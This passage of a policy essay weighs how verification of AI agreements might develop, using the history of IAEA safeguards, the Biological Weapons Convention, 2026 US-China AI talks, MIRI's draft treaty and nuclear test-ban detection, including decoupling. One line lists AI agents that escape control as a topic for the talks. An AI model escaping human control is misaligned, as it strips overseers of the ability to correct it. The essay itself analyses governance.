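Experience with inspections mainly changes how harmful governments expect them to be. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA history, according to which states would once have regarded unannounced inspections as an inadmissible infringement of their sovereignty. By 1998 such inspections were an important part of the system. States had also feared industrial espionage, but the agency reported that no government had complained of a leak of safeguards information since 1970. Such experience makes it easier for governments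 to accept more inspections, although it does not show that any of them are complying.

A dispute can show whether a party will explain itself when the evidence looks bad. In the scanner dispute at Votkinsk, the two sides found a technical fix within a month. Iran struggled to explain uranium particles that IAEA inspectors had found at three suspected sites. A candid explanation can justify more confidence only if the inspectors can check it, which may require access the original agreement did not provide.

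### Baker's case for an incomplete system

Baker worries that efforts to verify AI rules could stall for lack of legal powers and precedents, even after engineers have built the tools, so he wants the incomplete first system to be easy to extend. It would use methods that also work on a larger scale, and it would include broader legal powers than the parties at first intend to use. For example, an AI agreement might authorise visits to any site that draws more than 10 megawatts, while the parties begin by inspecting only declared clusters. If they later suspected that another such site housed a hidden cluster, they could visit it without a new treaty.

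Baker's main evidence is the growth of nuclear verification. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s, they expanded to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities, and in the 1990s the agency began to look for undeclared ones. The superpowers likewise relied on satellites in SALT I, added inspections in the INF Treaty, and extended those inspections to long-range missiles in START. Baker also suggests that a small system lets governments find out, while the stakes are low, whether they can live with the disadvantages of inspection.

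The history supports Baker's advice less strongly than it first appears to. He started from the strongest nuclear systems and found that each had a weaker predecessor, which does not show how many weak systems became strong. If only three of ten weak systems had grown strong, all three would still have had weak predecessors. His study also covers only nuclear agreements, so it leaves out the biological convention.

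### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's earlier inspection system, which repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, was based on a standard agreement from the early 1970s. Under it, states without nuclear weapons had to account for all their nuclear material, and inspectors checked the accounts.

Baker collects four explanations that experts have offered for this gap. The negotiators thought national intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities, and that producing nuclear material alone would be too difficult for most states. Far-reaching access for inspectors seemed politically unacceptable, and inspectors had no good methods for finding hidden sites. Intelligence agencies failed to find Iraq's programme. The other three beliefs were reasonable at the time but became less true as technology spread and states got used to inspections.

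Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. It came close to building a nuclear weapon, and other governments learned how close only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Years of clean inspections had covered only the declared buildings, so they provided almost no evidence about the ones next to them.

Some of the reforms that followed were quick because they needed no new legal authority. The IAEA concluded that its existing agreements allowed it to demand design information earlier and to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material, and it began using these powers, which it had not been doing. Other changes took longer because they needed new legal authority, which governments negotiated and set out in a model agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that adopt the protocol must declare more of their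 activities, including some at non-nuclear sites, and inspectors can visit a suspected site with far less political difficulty.

Each state had to ratify its own protocol. Baker reports that changes requiring ratification took years longer than those the agency could make by majority vote, and that fewer states have adopted them. By 2021, 132 states had both a standard agreement and a protocol in force. In 60 of them, the agency was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared nuclear material or activity. An open evaluation doesn't mean the agency is accusing a state of a violation. Publishing the number separates what inspectors have established from what they haven't, which helps to prevent the mistake that governments made about Iraq.

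Baker attributes the reforms mostly to Iraq, although he notes that events in North Korea and South Africa also contributed. Governments strengthened the safeguards because they had discovered that their confidence in them was unjustified, not because early success had made them confident. The third premise therefore needs amending. In this case, the limited system provided an agency, trained inspectors and unused powers, and its failure created the political will for reform.

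Governments were also lucky that a war over Kuwait exposed Iraq's programme before it had produced a weapon, and that they then had six years to agree on the new protocol. They may not have that long with AI. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, as assumed earlier, a fixed compute threshold would become 64 times weaker in six years.

### A weak start that stayed weak

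The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate and required no regular declarations. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet programme grew under the convention. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no other government had the right to send inspectors. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The Soviet signature was almost worthless as evidence, because a government that intended to cheat risked very little by signing.

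The parties tried to strengthen the convention. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, but many governments sent nothing. Negotiations on a protocol with declarations and visits began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, American officials thought the draft allowed too little access to deter cheating but too much to be safe. The convention still has no standing verification regime.

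### Why some systems grew

A revealed failure cannot be the whole explanation, because both the nuclear and the biological agreements had one in the early 1990s. The American and Soviet missile treaties added inspections without a comparable failure. So did the military confidence-building measures that began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, signed by the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most European states. At first, the signatories only announced large military exercises in advance. In 1986, they accepted inspections of suspicious military activity, with no right of refusal.

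| System | First version | Later version | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspections of research reactors | All declared facilities, then searches for secret ones | Growing experience, then Iraq |
| American and Soviet missile treaties | Satellites only | On-site inspections from 1987 | Better relations, and missiles that satellites could not easily monitor |
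| Helsinki measures | Notice of large exercises | Inspections from 1986 | Repeated renegotiation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No monitoring | Annual declarations, which many states omit | A revealed Soviet programme led to talks, but they failed |

One difference is that nuclear safeguards had a permanent agency that could act within its existing powers as soon as the failure came to light. The biological convention had no such agency, so governments had to negotiate everything from scratch. The nuclear case also had a better technical remedy, because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and a few particles can reveal a forbidden activity, while biological equipment can be used for both vaccines and weapons.

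It also mattered who would bear the burden of verification. The states that pressed hardest for stronger nuclear safeguards already had nuclear weapons, and the safeguards mainly constrained others. To ease complaints about unfairness, they volunteered for inspections at their own commercial plants. The biological protocol would have opened American laboratories and companies to foreign visitors, and the United States rejected it. The missile treaties show that a great power will sometimes accept such visits if its rival must too and the limits are valuable enough.

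Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Gains in verification can also be lost. According to War on the Rocks, Russia stopped sharing information under the latest version of the Helsinki measures in 2023, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China have made a weaker start on AI than most of these. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said it took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

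Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists subjects that Bessent thought the talks could cover, including AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start or what information the governments would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

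The War on the Rocks article on confidence-building argues that these measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to cause a war. They lack verification, and they do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two.

Such measures can last and develop. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference. But after half a century, the hotline was still only a way of sending messages. The Helsinki measures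 came to include inspections because they covered troop exercises, which inspectors could go and see.

An incident channel could still produce a little early confidence if each side sometimes learns about the other's incidents independently. Suppose the United States discovers five serious Chinese incidents through its own sources, and China reports all five. A government that concealed a third of its incidents at random would have only a 13% chance of reporting all five, so the reports would be some evidence that China was being open. The evidence would be weaker if China could guess which incidents the United States already knew about. It would also not show whether China was hiding training runs.

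Even this test requires both sides to agree on what an incident is. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarises, warns that they share no criteria for when to notify each other and no understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A written definition and a regular exercise with simulated alerts would be inexpensive first steps and would give the channel some procedures to build on.

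### What November added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would also exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reported that China's public summary did not list this subject.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first phrase might apply to a single drone choosing a target, while the second might apply only to the decision to launch an offensive.

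VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding on human control of military AI, so they do not settle the question. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

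Monitoring this rule would be harder than monitoring a compute threshold. A large training run needs chips and electricity, but a human decision inside a command centre leaves no trace that a satellite could detect. An officer who approved each machine recommendation within two seconds might satisfy the wording without exercising any judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. The understanding may influence how each military writes its own rules, but neither side can yet treat the other's promise as evidence of compliance.

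On his return, Trump announced that he and Xi had also agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The announcement was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

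The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Before that round, the month had produced an oral understanding and a promise of guardrails, but no published method of checking either. None of the conditions that helped nuclear safeguards grow was in place. There was no permanent technical body, and no inspector had any powers.

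### Building up to a halt in stages

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty that MIRI researchers drafted, is at the opposite extreme. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The drafters do not expect governments to adopt all this at once, so they propose reaching the full agreement in stages.

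The technical tasks suggest an order for the stages. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would have to locate the existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones as they left the factories. The coalition could monitor how operators use the chips only after these steps. A partial register of chips would be useful for a duty to declare very large runs, but a strict ban needs a nearly complete one.

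The final stage would be extremely hard to verify. With the chips assumed so far, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 100 chips about 116 days, while a run of 10²⁷ would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time. The 4,600 missing chips in the earlier sampling example could complete the smaller run in two and a half days. Verifiers would need to find enormous data centres in a first stage with a threshold of 10²⁷, but by the final stage they would have to account for groups of chips that fit in a single room.

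A slow build-up also conflicts with MIRI's reasons for urgency. The draft warns that some possible developments in AI would make robust monitoring impossible, and become more likely the longer an arrangement is delayed. Chips may spread to more places, and the supply chain may become less concentrated. The IAEA took about 25 years to get from its standard agreement to the Additional Protocol. Staging makes sense for AI only if verification improves faster than AI development becomes harder to detect.

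The draft tries to keep the agreement adaptable by giving control to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. A small council can change the rules quickly when its members agree. But if each has a veto, either can block every improvement. The IAEA has made quick changes by majority vote, which a council of two rivals cannot do.

The parties could instead agree on the later steps at the start. For example, the threshold might begin at 10²⁷ and fall tenfold each year unless both governments voted to stop it, which would bring it to 10²⁴ after three years. Tightening would then be the default, and neither side could loosen the rules alone. This would also address a fear that Baker records among the nuclear negotiators, that states might use flexible rules to weaken the safeguards. But a government unwilling to accept a halt today might also refuse to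 sign a schedule that leads to one. Each step could depend on a test of the verification tools, such as a trial in which inspectors try to find chips that a host government has hidden. A party that wanted delay could then dispute the results.

### False comfort and political will

A weak first agreement could leave the parties worse off if they trusted it too much. Suppose a government's intelligence agencies have a 50% chance each year of finding a rival's secret AI project. The two countries then sign an agreement that covers only declared sites, and the government moves so many analysts to other work that the chance falls to 25%. Inspectors can't make up the difference because they never visit undeclared sites. The agreement has halved the chance of detecting the most dangerous violation, even though inspectors regularly report that they have found no violations.

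Something similar happened with nuclear safeguards, whose negotiators relied on the intelligence agencies that later missed Iraq's programme. According to Baker, the gap in safeguards seems to have emboldened several states to run secret programmes. The remedy is to keep independent intelligence at full strength and to report separately on what inspectors have and have not checked. But a government that has just announced a successful deal has little incentive to publicise the deal's gaps.

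Another worry is that a first deal uses up the political will for a better one. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself and distract from the security benefits they are meant to bring. An administration could also point to its dialogue with China to resist demands for stronger action. In November, for example, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

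So far, the September measures do not seem to have had that effect, since Trump announced joint guardrails two months later. However, the dialogue may not be why he changed his position. KJZZ connects the timing with political pressure over a growing number of technology outages in the United States. Friendly statements about future guardrails are also weaker evidence of political will than the two governments paying for an inspectorate or opening a data centre to inspectors.

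The terms of the first deal affect the risk of exhausting political will. A dialogue with no deadline can continue indefinitely without producing anything. An agreement that expired after two years unless the parties had completed a chip register would force them to return to the subject, but it might also lapse at a bad time.

Liao expects AI mistakes to cost lives repeatedly until a catastrophic error makes governments reconsider. If he is right, AI verification may grow as nuclear safeguards did, after an undeniable failure. Governments that already had a chip register, trained inspectors and unused legal powers could respond within weeks, while those with only a hotline would first have to negotiate all three. But these preparations would help only if the failure left time to respond. Iraq had not yet built a weapon when its programme was discovered, whereas the first serious violation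 of an AI agreement might be discovered only after the violator had secured its lead.

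## How doubts about detection shaped the nuclear test ban

The fourth premise is that believing verification is impossible delays both the tools for it and the agreement. The nuclear test ban negotiations are a good case for checking this, because governments argued about detection for four decades. A country usually wants to test a new nuclear weapon design by exploding one, so a test ban makes new designs harder to rely on. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in 1958. A treaty against all nuclear explosions did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

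### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Tests in the open air are hard to hide because wind carries their radioactive debris across borders. A deep underground explosion usually leaves its debris sealed in the rock, and only a faint shaking of the ground reaches other countries. Seismic stations can record this shaking thousands of kilometres away, but they also record earthquakes.

The first waves to arrive, called P waves, squeeze and stretch the rock as they travel. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every seismic station should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, sending a push in some directions and a pull in others. A clear pull at one station therefore shows that the event was an earthquake. If every station records a push, the event may still have been an earthquake whose pulls went where there were no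 stations.

Small events are harder to identify, partly because vibrations from wind, waves and traffic can hide their slight first movement. Small earthquakes are also more common, with roughly ten times as many for each one-unit drop in magnitude. A method that identifies 90% of earthquakes would leave 10 out of 100 large ones unidentified, but 100 out of the 1,000 that are one unit smaller.

Seismologists later learned to use other clues, though these also work only when the signal is clear. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with P waves of the same size, and many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can drill.

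### The system of 1958

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a declassified CIA article by Scoville, describes the bargaining. The scientists agreed that sound waves, radio signals and debris would reveal most explosions in the air or at sea, so the need to detect underground tests determined the size of the monitoring network.

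The Western team first calculated that monitoring explosions of one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet team proposed 100. The conference had already accepted that at least five stations had to record a clear first movement of the ground to rule out an explosion, and a network of 100 stations would never achieve that for a one-kiloton event. The two sides then agreed to design the network for explosions of five kilotons, about a third of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The final plan had 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. Between 15 and 20 of the stations would be in the Soviet Union, each with a staff of 30 or more.

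Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events of that size unexplained every year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, this meant two to eight suspicious events a month. Inspectors would visit the sites and look for signs such as newly used mine shafts. If the suspicion was strong, they might drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

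Scoville thought the system would deter any country from secretly testing above one kiloton, as long as the treaty guaranteed inspections. He took the Soviets' push for a network sensitive enough to detect one kiloton as a sign that they didn't plan to cheat, since a government that did would have welcomed the Western suggestion of a higher limit. He expected Moscow to openly leave a ban rather than risk getting caught violating it.

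In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, President Eisenhower welcomed the experts' agreement and offered to negotiate a treaty based on their report. The three nuclear powers stopped testing later that year while they negotiated.

### A larger hole and a weaker signal

The experts had relied heavily on one American underground test, Rainier. In October 1958, shortly before the pause, the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. These produced weaker signals for their size than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes would look like five-kiloton explosions. American negotiators had to reopen figures that their Soviet counterparts had accepted a few months earlier.

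Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then described decoupling, a way to weaken the signal on purpose. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is packed tightly in rock, and the blast crushes the rock around it. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. The pressure there stays low enough for the rock to flex and spring back without breaking. As a result, much less of the energy travels away as seismic waves.

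Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, estimated that a test in a cavity in salt or hard rock would produce a seismic signal about 300 times weaker than an ordinary test in tuff, the volcanic rock in which Rainier had taken place. A 100-kiloton explosion would look like one of about a third of a kiloton. A cavity in salt a kilometre down would need a volume of about 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton, which means a sphere about 51 metres across for one kiloton and about 237 metres across for 100 kilotons. Digging the larger cavity would produce some 15 million tonnes of salt, but Latter reported that construction engineers thought even that was feasible.

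A series of experiments called Cowboy tested the idea with up to 2,000 pounds of ordinary explosive in two small salt cavities. The cavities made the signal about 120 times weaker than the same charge packed in salt. Latter still preferred a factor of 300 for comparisons with explosions in Nevada's tuff, because a packed explosion in salt already sends a signal two or three times weaker than one in tuff. The cavity's size mattered less than he expected. Even when the pressure on the walls was about 15 times the limit at which the rock could still spring back, the signal was about 30 times weaker. He concluded that a 20-kiloton bomb could go undetected in a cavity the size of ones that already existed.

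That was a large step from a ton of ordinary explosive, although Latter had theoretical reasons to expect that a nuclear explosion would decouple at least as well. In 1966, the United States tested decoupling with a 380-ton nuclear device in a Mississippi salt cavity left by an earlier explosion. The cavity made the signal about 70 times weaker, which confirmed that decoupling worked, though the reduction was smaller than in Cowboy.

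A government that wanted to muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling, would have to find suitable rock, dig the cavity and dispose of the waste without attracting attention. It would also have to stop radioactive gas from leaking through the rock and have a good idea of the yield in advance. Developing a weapon usually takes several tests, and each one would risk exposing the programme. In March 1959, a panel of American scientists under Lloyd Berkner judged decoupling to be the most promising method of concealment, but Berkner also noted possible deficiencies in the theory in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. According to War on the Rocks, opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made evasion look easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught.

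### Three inspections or seven

On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it was testing again, roughly as Scoville had predicted. The United States resumed underground tests in September. Negotiations continued, and the main dispute became how many inspections to allow each year. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the period, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three a year would be enough and that more would amount to spying. SIPRI traces this to a wider Soviet view that inspection without disarmament was espionage, while Americans considered promises to disarm empty without inspection.

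The two governments disagreed about what the American offer had been. In late 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean recalled Kuznetsov asking whether two or three inspections would be acceptable. Dean maintained that he had suggested eight to ten, but the Soviets said they had understood two to four. In December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the supposed offer. In his reply, also published by the American Presidency Project, Kennedy said that even eight to ten was a substantial concession.

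| Period | Western request per year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1962 | 12 to 20 | At times three, at times none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | Two or three |
| Early 1963 | Seven | Three |
| April 1963 | About four (30 over seven years, according to press reports) | Two or three, with a hint of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | Limited treaty sought if a full ban failed | None |

The two sides met ten times in January 1963 and exchanged a good deal of technical information. The Soviets provided a list of 73 seismic stations and later gave measurements of background noise at three proposed sites for automatic stations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviets then ended the private talks and moved the negotiations back to Geneva. Later that year, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote in a message prepared for Khrushchev that the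 gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). A newspaper report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), describes the Western offer of a lump sum of inspections.

In February 1963, CIA director John McCone recorded the technical estimates behind the American position in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency, told him to expect 40 or 50 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union, of which intelligence might explain up to half. Foster thought six inspections would be acceptable, although official policy was still ten. His staff believed that the Soviets could probably get away with one small test, or perhaps a few, but not with a useful series.

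A simple calculation shows how much difference it made whether there were three inspections or seven. Suppose 20 events remain suspicious after intelligence analysis, and inspectors choose among them at random. If one of the 20 is a secret test, three inspections have a 15% chance of including it and seven have a 35% chance. If six are tests, the chances of including at least one are 68% and 96%. But inspectors could visit the right place and find nothing, since the debris would be far underground. If they recognised a test site only half the time, the chances of detecting at least one of the six tests would fall to 39% and 71%.

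By the thresholds in the earlier deterrence examples, three inspections would deter the series if the gain was small (20%), but even seven would be too few if the gain was large (83%). Seismologists could estimate how many earthquakes would look suspicious, but not how much the Soviet Union would gain from a secret test. Under Eisenhower, American officials had insisted that any quota rest on scientific facts. The number fell from about twenty to seven partly because seismology improved, but no calculation showed that seven was the right number.

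In July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators turned to a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The three governments signed this Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### Research pays off while testing continues

Doubts about detection had already led the US government to fund research. Project Vela, which began in 1959, included satellites to look for explosions in space and a large seismology programme. It supplied standard instruments to more than 100 stations around the world, so that scientists could compare their records directly. Foster had already taken Vela's results into account in his estimate of 40 or 50 suspicious events. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that progress in seismology had made the American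 demand for inspections look unwarranted.

Vela is evidence against a simple version of the fourth premise, because doubts about detection did not stop the American government from developing tools for it. Officials treated detection as a problem that research could reduce, and they were right, but the research did not soon lead to a ban.

From 1976, scientists from many countries worked on detection together in the Group of Scientific Experts at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The group designed a system for sharing seismic data and tested it in several international exercises before governments had agreed on a treaty that would use it. War on the Rocks cites the group's two decades of work as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement. Much of the design was ready when governments negotiated a comprehensive treaty in the 1990s.

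### The argument over 150 kilotons

In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (1993), an article by Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine, explains how they chose that limit. The director of the US disarmament agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The US government then raised the figure overnight because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could easily monitor all three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with detection.

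Both countries observed the treaty from 1976, although the Senate did not approve it until 1990. American analysts soon reported that several Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Nobody doubted that the explosions had taken place, and the dispute was about their size. Analysts estimated it from the strength of the P waves with a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction,

where *M* is the seismic magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants based on past tests. The American constants came from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler and absorbs less, so the same explosion looks larger there.

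American scientists had known about this error since the 1960s. In 1965, they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977, a scientific panel of the US Air Force agreed that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to make sure the yields were not underestimated. If the full error was as large in Kazakhstan as in Alaska, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still look like about 290 after half the correction on the logarithmic scale. The panel's caution made analysts less likely to miss a violation but more likely to report a false one.

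From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but van der Vink and Paine found that all of them fell within the scatter expected from legal tests.

The Reagan administration also said that its estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A defense official told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300, twice the limit. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring above 600. A country planning to cheat could not know in advance whether its test would be underestimated or overestimated.

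Combining different kinds of wave would have reduced the random error. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*Z*. With *K* = 2, using two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and using three reduces it to 1.5. Combining methods would not have corrected a bias they all shared, because that requires explosions of known size at the site.

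In June 1988, a congressional committee asked William Burns, the director of the disarmament agency, to explain the charge of likely Soviet violations. He said the United States wanted to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so, which was why "it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty". Burns treated the lack of proof of Soviet compliance as evidence of violations.

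### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could be about as accurate.

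A more serious disadvantage for a complete ban was that CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because engineers have to install its cable before the explosion. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded these limits as "virtues". They hoped that spending time on a method with no use for a complete ban would make it easier to resist demands for one.

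The two governments tried the methods side by side in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each invited the other's scientists to measure an explosion at its own test site. CORRTEX reportedly measured the American test in Nevada at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department said the test was legal, and the readings were consistent with that, since a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 will sometimes give 160 for an explosion below the limit. The United States had not made the same allowance for measurement error when it judged Soviet tests.

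Seismic stations near the Soviet test site could have settled much of the dispute earlier. In 1979, the United States proposed a station at the Russian city of Obninsk. Moscow accepted, but the United States then withdrew because of new export controls following the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, installed three temporary stations around the test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The next year, members of Congress proposed a government network of 12 stations. The White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists lacked hard data from the Soviet Union.

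This episode supports the fourth premise much better than Vela does. Officials cited missing evidence as a reason to distrust seismic monitoring and turned down a chance to collect it. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since Paine worked for the environmental group and van der Vink for a university consortium that later installed stations in the Soviet Union. But their strongest evidence comes from the administration's own testimony.

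The Senate approved the threshold treaty unanimously in September 1990, after the two governments had agreed on new inspection rules. Since 1976, the United States had carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

### A comprehensive treaty that is not in force

Governments then became more willing to stop testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and announced a moratorium a year later. France joined in April 1992. That September, Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American tests and ordered an end to them after 1996 unless another country was still testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

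The treaty's monitoring network is designed to include 170 seismic stations, about as many as the Geneva experts wanted in 1958. Other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the head of the organisation that runs the network says it can detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more. The 1958 experts designed their system for explosions ten times that size.

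The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea conducted between 2006 and 2017. The first probably had a yield of less than a kiloton, and the network was still incomplete at the time. These detections show that the network works for ordinary underground tests. They are weaker evidence that it would detect a test that a government tried to hide, because North Korea announced its tests and made no known attempt to weaken their signals.

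The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, short of the two-thirds majority needed for approval. Doubts about detection were part of the debate. A month before the vote, American intelligence had detected two events near the Russian test site at Novaya Zemlya and reportedly could not identify them. The Acronym Institute replied that no verification system is perfect and that the treaty would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Opponents also had objections that better detection would not have resolved. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (1999) complained that the treaty would permanently bar American tests and that overambitious arms control often backfires.

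The treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes that the United States and China have signed it but not ratified it. American policymakers were still debating in 2025 whether to reconsider ratification, according to *Proceedings December 2025* (2026).

In February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its treaty obligations. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the monitoring network's limit of 500 tonnes, and the network's head said the data alone could not establish their cause. China called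 the claim groundless, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). In mid-February, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reported that no other government had confirmed the claim.

Decoupling is much more practical at this scale. By Latter's rule for salt, a 300-tonne explosion needs a cavity only about 34 metres across. Better monitoring has therefore reduced the size of test a country might hope to hide, but it has not eliminated doubts about detection. Inspecting the site would be one of the best ways to resolve those doubts, but members can request an inspection only once the treaty is in force. The doubts have themselves contributed to the failure to ratify it.

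### Did doubt block the ban?

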